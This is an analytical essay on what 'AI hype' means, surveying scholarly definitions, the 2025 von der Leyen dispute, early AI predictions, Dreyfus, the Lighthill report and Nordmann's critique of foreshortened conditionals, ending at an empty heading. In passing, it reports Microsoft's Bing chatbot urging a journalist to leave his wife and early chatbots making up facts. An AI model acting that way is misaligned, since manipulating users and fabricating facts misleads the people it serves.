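# The charge of AI hype and the accurate description of fast AI progress

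## What people mean when they call a claim about AI hype

AI hype is the overstatement of what artificial intelligence can do or will soon do. People who use the term usually imply that the overstatement is meant to win money, attention or influence. They apply it to company announcements, newspaper stories, research papers and politicians' speeches, and since 2023 also to warnings that AI is dangerous. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), writes that AI has gone through several hype cycles since the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. Some ended in "AI winters", when funding dried up for all of AI or for parts of it, such as neural networks.

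Someone who calls a claim hype may mean any of four things:

1. The claim goes further than its evidence.
2. The evidence is weak, or outsiders cannot inspect it.
3. The speaker gains if people believe the claim.
4. Belief in the claim does harm.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and arguments about hype often go wrong because one side proves one and assumes the rest. A 2025 dispute involved all four. That May, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that people used to expect AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." More than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the statement, RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. By November, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the request, according to Shrishak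 and Birhane (2025) in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*.

The signatories had good support for their criticism of the evidence. According to the copy of their letter in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a disclosure they obtained from the Commission showed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. These statements are opinions, and the three men sell AI models or the chips that run them, so the third part also holds, at least for von der Leyen's sources.

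The harm is less clear. Shrishak and Birhane list a Commission chatbot project that will cost about €7 million over three years, nearly €200 million in payments to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services, and a plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity. But the cloud payments date from 2020 to 2024, before the speech. Their article also contains no measurement of how well AI systems reasoned in 2025 or how fast they were improving. Without one, it can show that the claim that AI was about to approach human reasoning was badly sourced, but not that it was wrong.

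A shorter example, from mathematics, shows why a speaker's interest in a claim does not settle whether it is true. In June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which more than 2,300 people have since endorsed, according to Leiden University (2026). Mind Matters reported that the signatories warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities and said developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate them. Developers do have that incentive, but when a company publishes a formal proof, written in a language that lets a computer check every step, the proof passes or fails regardless of what the company stands to earn.

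When someone has an interest in a claim, that is a reason to ask for the evidence. The interest matters a great deal when a company describes a test that nobody else can run, but hardly at all when anyone can repeat the test. The same applies to critics, who also have interests, such as selling books and protecting their reputations.

### How scholars define hype

The narrowest definition is in *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2024), where the philosopher Adriana Placani defines hype as the misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI's capabilities and performance. Placani focuses on human-like language as a source of hype. One example is a 2018 *New York Times* article in which the writer credited the chess program AlphaZero with insight and with playing "intuitively and beautifully". Another is a study in which health professionals compared answers from ChatGPT and physicians to 195 patients' questions.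 They rated 45 percent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against fewer than 5 percent of the physicians'.

Placani objects that empathy involves sharing another person's feelings, so calling the chatbot empathetic overstates what it is. The objection to the word is fair, but the professionals did prefer the chatbot's answers by a wide margin. Similarly, AlphaZero did beat the reigning computer champion, whatever one thinks of the adjectives used to describe it. On this definition, one must know what a system can do before calling a description of it hype, and with AI that knowledge goes out of date quickly.

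Kristen Intemann's *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022) gives a fuller account, drawn from science communication in general. It defines hype as an inappropriate exaggeration of benefits, or of the evidence for them, that hides risks or encourages conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Writers can hype a result without lying or intending to mislead. For example, a 2016 *Washington Post* headline said Stanford researchers were "stunned" by a stem-cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and was designed to test safety, not whether the treatment worked. Six patients suffered serious adverse effects. The science was adequate for its modest purpose, and the article mentioned the trial's limits but exaggerated through its emphasis. Writers can also exaggerate by omission, as when sports reporters describe the injections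 that star athletes receive without mentioning that trials have found little sign of a benefit.

This separates hype from fraud, in which someone fabricates the results. It also raises a difficulty, because scientists go beyond their evidence whenever they generalise from a sample or make a prediction, and people who must decide what to fund or regulate need predictions. So Intemann argues that deciding whether an exaggeration is inappropriate requires two value judgments. The first is about the purpose of the communication. For example, a grant proposal for expert reviewers can acceptably dwell on promise in a way that a press release can't. The second is about how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether a statement is hype.

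Intemann reserves the word "hype" for optimism and calls the pessimistic version alarmism. The consequences of being wrong matter in judging alarmism too. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt discovered that bisphenol A, a chemical leaching from plastic cages and bottles, was damaging the eggs of laboratory mice, and she began to warn the public based on very limited data. Industry representatives called Hunt and others who gave the same warning alarmists. But manufacturers were using the chemical in baby bottles, and Intemann thinks possible grave harm to infants can justify a warning on evidence too weak to support a sales claim.

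A warning about AI and an advertisement for it need different standards of evidence. Many critics apply one standard to both, and some call the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps advertise a product by assuming it has the powers claimed for it. The opposite of exaggerating what AI systems can do is underclaiming, the error of implying that they can do less than the evidence shows.

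Sociologists now mostly study the present effects of promises about technology rather than whether the promises are true. The sociology of expectations, a field that studies how beliefs about the future shape technology, examines how a promise attracts money and allies, gives a project legitimacy and helps many separate actors move in the same direction. Harro van Lente described the process in the 1990s as a cycle. Someone makes a general promise; funders, users and regulators turn it into specific requirements; people then measure progress against those requirements, and the promoters strengthen, qualify or drop the promise. This happens whether or not the promise comes true, so showing that a technology was hyped in this sense doesn't show whether it works.

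Neil Pollock and Robin Williams study hype as something that organisations routinely assess and manage. Industry analysts rate technology vendors' promises for the companies that might buy from them, and the vendors employ specialists to brief the analysts. Pollock and Williams call the result "tamed hype". Its best-known product is the research firm Gartner's hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time. Brooks explains that the curve rises from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and climbs slowly to a "plateau of productivity". In November 2024 Gartner placed generative AI just past the peak. Brooks thinks that AI has followed the curve, but Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) notes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that other researchers have criticised it as inaccurate and simplistic. Because the curve tracks expectations,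 a technology can fall into the trough while its capabilities keep improving.

### The critics' case

Jascha Bareis's *Ask Me Anything* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to ChatGPT, though much less neutrally. Bareis looked for recurring metaphors and motifs in the web pages of six chatbots, public statements by seventeen prominent figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He found four building blocks.

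Bareis calls the first block strategic ignorance, meaning that companies presented systems that predict text as if they were stores of knowledge. The plainest example is OpenAI's invitation to "Ask me anything". The second is the weird and eerie, the fascinated alarm over chatbots that seemed to have a dark side. It peaked when the journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The third is the battle, a spectacle of giant companies racing one another. Journalists did more than executives to create it, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the *Times* that the word "race" sometimes worried him. The last block, "crossing the line of the normal", is the talk of apocalypse or salvation that culminated in the open letters of 2023. One letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and another compared the risk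 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic that people create by staging emotions and circulating a promise of value that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". He argues that someone always profits from hype and that the people he calls hypers are more indifferent to the truth than dishonest.

This is a persuasive account of how the excitement spread, within the limits of one newspaper and a hand-picked set of speakers. But Bareis defines hype partly by its implausibility, which reading texts for motifs cannot establish, even though he says that categories such as evidence and plausibility do not capture hype. His technical argument is that language models only map statistical relationships between pieces of text and so are not designed for facts or logic. That explains why early chatbots made things up, but it does not set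 a limit on what such systems can learn to do. They have since demonstrated mathematical reasoning, which one might have expected his argument to rule out.

The best-known statement of the charge is *The AI Con* (2025), a book for general readers by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. *The AI Con* defines hype as the aggrandisement of something that you, the consumer, must buy or invest in early "lest you miss out". Hanna told KQED that AI hype rests on this fear, such as a manager's fear that competitors will pull ahead or a teacher's fear that students will be unprepared.

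Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term. It lumps together at least five kinds of automation (making decisions about people, classifying inputs, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images), so success in one makes the others seem intelligent. They want people to name the specific task a machine automates, which is good advice whether one thinks AI is overrated or underrated.

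Bender and Hanna's second argument is that speculation about AI destroying humanity draws attention away from the people whom automated systems already hurt. At a US Senate forum in late 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, and reportedly got answers from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna regard such figures as fantasy that flatters the people in the room. The people already hurt include Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in 2020 after a face-recognition system wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a thief on a surveillance video. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Teenagers also use "undressing" apps to make fake pornographic images of their classmates.

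These harms are well documented, but they point to opposite conclusions about what AI can do. The police trusted a system that worked less well than they believed, as one would expect if the charge of hype were right, while the undressing apps do harm because they work. A present injustice is also not evidence against a future danger, since both can be real. Bender and Hanna assume part of their conclusion when they say that sellers of AI want people to believe it can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". One would have to find out, task by task, whether a task requires these. Bender and Hanna wrote in late 2024, and the answer has changed for many tasks since then.

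### Five kinds of statement

People attach the label to statements that differ in what they assert and therefore in what would count against them.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker asserts | What would show that it goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a present result | A system did this, under these conditions | The result fails when others repeat the test, or the wording is broader than the conditions |
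| Extrapolated trend | A quantity has grown at this rate and will go on doing so | Poor measurements, or a good reason to expect the growth to slow |
| Dated forecast | This will happen, or has this probability of happening, by a given time | The time passes without the event; for probabilities, a poor record over many forecasts |
| Conditional projection | If this happens, that follows | The consequence does not follow from the condition |
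| Scenario | Events could unfold in this way | An impossible step, or more confidence than the author's reasons support |

Von der Leyen made a dated forecast, though a loose one, since she did not say what would count as approaching human reasoning. Brooks gives a clearer example. Some people predicted that self-driving trucks would soon be on the roads, and social scientists began working on new occupations for the drivers who would lose their jobs. The trucks had not arrived by the predicted time, and the social scientists had already spent some effort preparing for them.

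A conditional claim is not refuted just because its consequence has not happened yet. The *New York Times* printed an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors, which Bareis counts as part of the frenzy, under the headline "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us". The headline gives no date and does not claim that people will fail to master AI. A critic can dispute that such a failure would lead to AI mastering us, or complain of what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called foreshortening, in which readers drop the "if" and treat the consequence as coming.

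Scenarios and long-range promises attract a different complaint. Belsunces Gonçalves coins the term "deep hype" for visions of a transformed civilisation that are too distant and uncertain for anyone to verify now. His main example is talk of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task that a human can. He is right that a promise with no date and no definition cannot be refuted and can attract investment for years. But this is a fault in the evidence, the second part of the charge, and does not show that the promise is false or even exaggerated. Scientists who project the harm from global warming also describe a future that nobody can inspect, and we judge their work by its reasoning and inputs. A scenario with dates and intermediate steps can be checked as the dates arrive, and to that extent it is not deep hype.

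### Capability, use, economic effect and share prices

Much confusion comes from using evidence about one thing to support a claim about another. What an AI system can do when someone tests it is separate from how many people use it and from its effect on productivity, jobs or profits. Its developer's share price is also separate, because it reflects what investors will pay today for earnings they expect later.

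AI's popularity, market value, reliability and capabilities can diverge for years. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, although, as Bareis points out, it made up facts just as earlier, less popular chatbots had. Its popularity was a poor guide to its reliability. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes an industry with inflated valuations and widespread "AI washing", the practice of selling products as AI when they contain little or none. The report also finds clearly demonstrated capabilities, from protein folding to mathematical reasoning, and substantial revenue at the leading companies. These findings are consistent, because a collapse in share prices would show that investors had paid too much but would not change any test result.

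Bender and Hanna tell a story to show how much money and hype surrounded the start of the deep-learning era, but it also illustrates the point. In December 2012 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned their company, which had no product and a website with only a name on it. Google won at $44 million. Judged by its business, the company looked like a small bubble, but it had a research paper showing that deep learning worked, and the method in that paper went on to change the whole field.

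### What AI researchers said in 2025

One might expect the people who build and study AI to be the best judges of whether the public overrates it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked them in a survey for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

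Of those who answered, 79 percent disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of research and development, including 32 percent who disagreed strongly. Brooks, who chaired the chapter on the subject, concludes that a strong and consistent portion felt the public's view was overblown.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 36 percent of the respondents, about 170 people, chose to answer this group of questions, and Brooks warns that they were self-selected. People who are annoyed by hype are more likely to choose questions about it. The statement also didn't specify the direction of the mismatch, so a researcher who thought the public underrated AI would have disagreed with it too. Most who disagreed probably did have overstatement in mind, since 74 percent said that hype was driving the directions of AI research. But they were answering a question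 about how the mismatch hinders research, which assumes that a mismatch exists and that it hinders research. The survey also predates the report's publication in March 2025, so it records opinion about the systems of that time.

About 78 percent of the same respondents wanted the community to fact-check claims about AI, and 87 percent wanted it to teach the public, including journalists and investors, about the variety of AI techniques. Fewer supported a public repository of predictions with regular checks on their accuracy. Brooks reports 59 percent support for it, made up of 40 percent who agreed and 29 percent who strongly agreed, but those add up to 69 percent, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

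## The early promises of AI and the Lighthill report, 1957 to 1973

Any public record of AI predictions would have to start with the talk that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and they published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" such machines would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. They also made four predictions for the next ten years, which critics of AI have quoted ever since.

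| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No earlier than 1996; the exact date depends on which theorem one counts as important |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear date, since Simon and Newell named neither the critics nor the standard |
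| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | It has not |

The date for the theorem is the hardest to settle. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. But few mathematicians would call it important, so a strict reader would choose a later result.

Simon and Newell had evidence for their predictions. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines that Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) mention a program that learned to tell two written characters apart, another that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer in Illinois that composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. Their own program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in logic. Simon told the audience that such examples were "still very few".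 The predictions also relied on the speed of research in the field, which nobody had measured.

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network simulated on an IBM computer. It learned after fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Given what reporters had seen, this was hype by any definition. But the article also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly, and neural networks descended from Rosenblatt's now do both.

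Critics who accuse AI of hype usually also cite three later quotations, which are not equally reliable. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The quotation is accurate, and the prediction failed. I. J. Good was more careful the same year, calling an "ultraintelligent machine" more probable than not within the century. In a 1967 textbook, Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, omits some words from the middle of this sentence without marking the cut, but the meaning is the same.

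The third quotation is doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", but he later said that the reporter had misquoted him. His other statements make this plausible. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) quotes, from a later work by Hubert Dreyfus, a 1968 press release for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which Minsky gave the figure as thirty years. That forecast also failed, but it is much less embarrassing.

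### What Dreyfus objected to

The philosopher Dreyfus was the first critic to compare the promises of AI with what its programs could do. According to Brey (2001), he made contact with the RAND Corporation through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, and RAND hired him to evaluate its AI work, which Newell and Simon led. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) as a result.

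Its first part describes a pattern of early success, bold prediction and then a stall. Chess is the best example because we can trace how the claim grew. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw described a chess program that was "not yet fully debugged" but good in the opening. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the correct textbook replies into the middle game. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

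Dreyfus found a similar case in geometry, where a leading cyberneticist had praised a program for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof was of the elementary theorem that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus had published it around AD 300. In machine translation, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million in the ten years after researchers built the first mechanical dictionary. Researchers had solved the easy problems quickly, which made people think a working system was close, but the few problems that remained were the hard ones.

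Dreyfus also accused Simon of keeping quiet about the difficulties. This annoyed people in the field, and Seymour Papert of MIT used "Liars?" as the heading for the chapter on this accusation in his rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

The rest of Dreyfus's paper is more ambitious. He argued that people process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot copy:

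- *Fringe consciousness* is the dim awareness of a whole situation that lets a chess player notice a promising area of the board without counting out every move.
- *Essence/accident discrimination* is seeing which features of a problem matter, where a program has to proceed by trial and error.
- *Ambiguity tolerance* is using context to grasp what a sentence means without listing all its possible meanings.

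He concluded that progress on activities that need these abilities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

Dreyfus was largely right about the state of the field in 1965 but wrong about its limits. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching an enormous number of chess positions, without anything like fringe consciousness. Language models running on digital computers handle ambiguous sentences, though Dreyfus could fairly reply that they use networks loosely modelled on the brain rather than the hand-written rules he was attacking. He mistakenly inferred from the way people do a task, and from the failure of existing programs, that no digital program could do it.

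### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the charge of hype came from inside the scientific establishment. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects. It asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and corresponding. The *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, contains his survey and four replies.

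Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning practical tasks such as recognising print or inferring a chemical's structure from laboratory data. Category C was computer-based study of the central nervous system, which belonged with psychology and neurobiology. Category B was the bridge between them, which he called "building robots". It included any device or program that mimicked human abilities without being of direct use, such as programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks on a table.

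Lighthill thought that categories A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. Programs succeeded there when programmers gave them extensive, detailed knowledge of one narrow problem. The general-purpose programs of category B had disappointed almost everyone, and without them he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

The main cause Lighthill gave was the combinatorial explosion. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. A program that examines every line of play two moves deep, counting each side's move separately, must look at 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. At four moves the number is about 1.5 million, and at six about 1.8 billion. With *b* choices at each step, looking *d* steps ahead means checking *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possibilities, so a computer 35 times as fast can search only one move further in chess. He argued that the same growth would defeat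 any general system that had to combine items from a large store of knowledge, however much computers improved.

John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They usually used the word *heuristic* to mean a device for reducing it. He also thought Lighthill's categories left out the field's central activity, the study of problem-solving for its own sake. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made much the same complaint and proposed that Lighthill's category B should stand for basic research.

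But McCarthy conceded that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates and been wrong, and he wished that such people would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He himself bet £250 that computer chess would improve markedly by 1978, and lost.

The report did great damage in Britain. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and the next major British programme came only after a review meeting in 1982. It is less clear how far failed promises were the reason. Edinburgh, the leading centre, wanted an expensive American computer, and its senior researchers were quarrelling. One of them, Jim Howe, later recalled that the council commissioned the review because it had heard about the quarrels. Bushell adds that the council gave Lighthill a fairly strong indication of what it expected him to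 find.

Galanos, who collected Howe's recollection and others, doubts that there was a general "AI winter", since research continued in the United States and expert systems, programs built on specialists' knowledge, soon attracted money. Geoffrey Hinton, whose company Google later bought, was one of the people who left Britain. He had begun a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in the year the council commissioned Lighthill's report, when most of the field considered such work eccentric. A funder who concluded from the failed promises that AI was a poor investment would have missed the work that later succeeded.

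### Programs named after their ambitions

Some of the overselling came from the names researchers gave their programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", names that describe the ability researchers hope a program or procedure will have. If a programmer calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, readers will assume that it understands something, and so may the programmer. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. He also criticized the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and thought "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more honest.

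*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) makes a similar complaint about today's vocabulary. Words such as "reasoning" and "introspection" have narrow technical definitions but bring to mind the human ability, and researchers can retreat to the definition when challenged. The paper calls this "glosslighting". It is a real problem, but McDermott's remedy can also vindicate a system. Renaming a language model's "reasoning" as "text the model writes before its answer" does not change its scores on mathematics problems.

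### What past failures can show about present claims

People often argue that because AI was oversold before, it must be oversold now. Lighthill already used a form of this argument. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with a human scale of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and had described the awe-inspiring possibilities of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it would be wise to compare past predictions with performance. Neither kind of machine arrived by the predicted date.

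A list of failed predictions cannot show how often predictions fail. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open" and has no heading for predictions that came true. Estimating the failure rate requires a sample collected without knowing how the predictions would turn out, or at least without selecting them by outcome.

The best early attempt is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the future of AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range, or the year by which the author gave AI a 50 percent chance. He and Sotala then compared experts with non-experts and looked at how many years ahead each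 person's predicted date was.

The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

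There is good reason to distrust a date based on an expert's feeling, because forecasters of human-level AI rarely learn whether they were right in time to improve, and people seem to say "about twenty years" in any decade. But Armstrong and Sotala concluded that we should be much less certain about the date, so AI could come sooner as well as later.

The failure of all the expired predictions means less than it appears to, because until an event happens, every prediction that it would have happened by now is wrong, whether the event is a year away or a century. Everyone who predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match by the end of 1996 was wrong, but Deep Blue did it five months later.

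Whether a late prediction counts as wrong depends on how it was meant to be used. Galanos notes that some historians of AI think critics have been too harsh on Simon and Newell, because their predictions came true after a delay. That is generous, since the chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten and would have badly misled anyone who had planned a career or a budget around 1967. But Dreyfus and many others were arguing about what computers could ever do, and a forty-year delay hardly matters to that question. Sceptics were wrong too. Lighthill wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

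The choice of past cases also matters. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea that nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, which they wrote was probably not about to happen, as the problem's age suggested. Simon treated insight as grind when he wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would produce important theorems and significant music. Anyone who now names a date for human-level AI based on a few impressive demonstrations does the same, as von der Leyen did in 2025. But Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, rested on a measured trend and did extremely well. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded from five case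 studies that explicit models generally do better than expert judgement.

The record of this period is least useful for judging a measured result. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and no later disappointment changed that number. Simon and Newell erred when they generalized from those theorems to all the problems people can solve. When somebody reports today that a system passed a test, the failures of the 1960s are a reason to examine closely what that person infers from the result, but finding out whether the system passed requires checking the test.

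## Can an "if, then" projection be hype? The nanotechnology dispute of 2007

The founders of AI put dates on their predictions, so anyone could later check them. A statement of the form "if this happens, then that will follow" is harder to test, because it can be true even if neither event happens. A critic who calls it hype therefore has to explain what it exaggerates. One of the most careful attempts to do so came out of a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

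In the early 2000s, nanotechnology enthusiasts promised cheap abundance, machines that read thoughts and an end to ageing. Three researchers in Toronto warned in 2003 that ethics was falling behind the science, and that only closing the gap immediately could prevent a moratorium on nanomaterials. Ethicists responded. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studies science policy, counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports.

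Nordmann thought that much of this work concerned technologies nobody knew how to build. He had argued this two years earlier in *If and Then* (2007), a paper about the ethics of "enhancing" human beings.

### How the "if" drops out

Nordmann criticizes sentences in which the "if" part suggests a possible technology and the "then" part gives a consequence that seems to need attention now. Readers who first thought the technology improbable end up worrying about how to live with it. Nordmann's term for this is foreshortening the conditional.

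His clearest example is immortality. He accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The foreshortened version drops the condition and replaces the question with a verdict that anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality in a relevant period is complicit in murder. The accusation thus moves from people in the future who withhold a treatment to people today who doubt that there will be one. The result is a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

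Nobody Nordmann quotes says anything quite so crude. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey comes closest, since he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. But someone could agree with him and still think ageing is incurable. So the example explains the mistake but doesn't show how often people make it.

The real cases in the paper are milder. A *Guardian* article reported a prediction that within 30 years people would routinely use memory enhancements and brain implants. It dismissed the suspicion that this was far-fetched by calling the prediction the most conservative of several scenarios under debate. As Nordmann points out, the article did not base this assessment on what brain scientists or medical researchers thought. It used the fact that people were making the prediction as evidence for it. James Wilsdon of the think tank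 Demos wrote of enhancement technologies moving out of science fiction "into the laboratory, and eventually into the marketplace". Wilsdon wanted an open public debate about these technologies, but he described this move without an "if".

Nordmann also objected to graphs of exponential progress. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line that is easy to extend. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others had drawn such lines for technology as a whole, using Moore's law as their model. Nordmann replied that Moore's law held partly because the computer industry used it as a plan, and that academic historians of technology did not consider the broader graphs credible.

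Nordmann found a small example in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and about 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, assuming "a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate at something like the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that people who have Moore's law in mind hear "if present trends continue" as a virtual assurance.

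The arithmetic is also poor. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 6,000 bits at Nordmann's eight bits per letter. If the rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would have reached that speed around 2013, and by 2020 they would have been communicating more than 200 times as fast as people talk. If it had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, they would have managed about four words a minute in 2020. The predicted date fits neither curve, and two measurements are too few to choose between them. The number of data points and the quality of the measurements matter for graphs of AI progress too.

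Nordmann went further and denied that any trend led from such devices to "speech-like communication of thought". In 2023 teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, each reported an implant that turned a patient's attempts to speak into text, at 62 and 78 words a minute respectively. The implants pick up the brain's instructions to the muscles of speech rather than thoughts, so Nordmann's philosophical point still holds. But the practical goal in the minutes was much less remote than he suggested, and the direction they predicted was fairly accurate, although their argument for a date was bad.

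### Credulity, wasted attention and unintelligibility

Nordmann's first objection is that this style of argument rests on credulity, because people who see themselves as tough-minded planners for the future are taking promoters at their word. In particular, he says, they confuse what is physically possible, meaning anything the laws of nature do not forbid, with what engineers can build. According to *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about a working group that Nordmann addressed near Edinburgh, he wanted scientists with the courage to draw this distinction in public and a committee of historians and statisticians to examine Kurzweil's thesis.

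Nordmann accused the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, of credulity. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann took this as an inference from "we cannot be certain" to "both outcomes are equally likely", and compared it to the way creationists argue. But Bostrom gave no probability in that passage. He said, correctly, that the possibility deserved thought, and Nordmann attacked a stronger claim than Bostrom had made.

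Nordmann's second objection is that ethical concern is a scarce resource, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the present. While ethicists discussed the privacy of thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes for deep-brain stimulation. The treatment relieves tremor and severe depression, but it also affects patients' moods and leaves them dependent on a device that somebody controls from outside.

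Nordmann's third objection is that the questions are unintelligible. We cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge whether a radically altered human being would be better. Instead, people imagine enhancing one trait at a time, such as strength, intelligence or lifespan. This may be a good argument against visions of a new humanity, but it has little to do with hype. Most conditionals about technology are intelligible. Anyone can understand the claim that law firms will hire fewer translators if machines learn to translate contracts reliably, and then ask whether it is true.

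### The conditional that Nordmann accepts

Nordmann does allow some "if, then" statements about the future. His example is that if global warming continues on its current trend, the Netherlands will be under water "within a few decades". People responded by asking whether the trend was real and likely to continue, and whether anyone could stop it, not by working out an ethics for life under water. Researchers can investigate these questions because they are about the past and present, and the answers determine whether the "if" will come true. In Nordmann's account, foreshortening partly means skipping these questions.

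Nordmann's contrast is useful, but he examined the "if" carefully without questioning a badly exaggerated "then" in the example. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, excluding any acceleration in the loss of polar ice. Much of the Netherlands already lies below sea level, behind dikes. A continued trend would have been expensive and dangerous for the Dutch, but it would not have submerged their country in a few decades.

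### Replies from Roache and Grunwald

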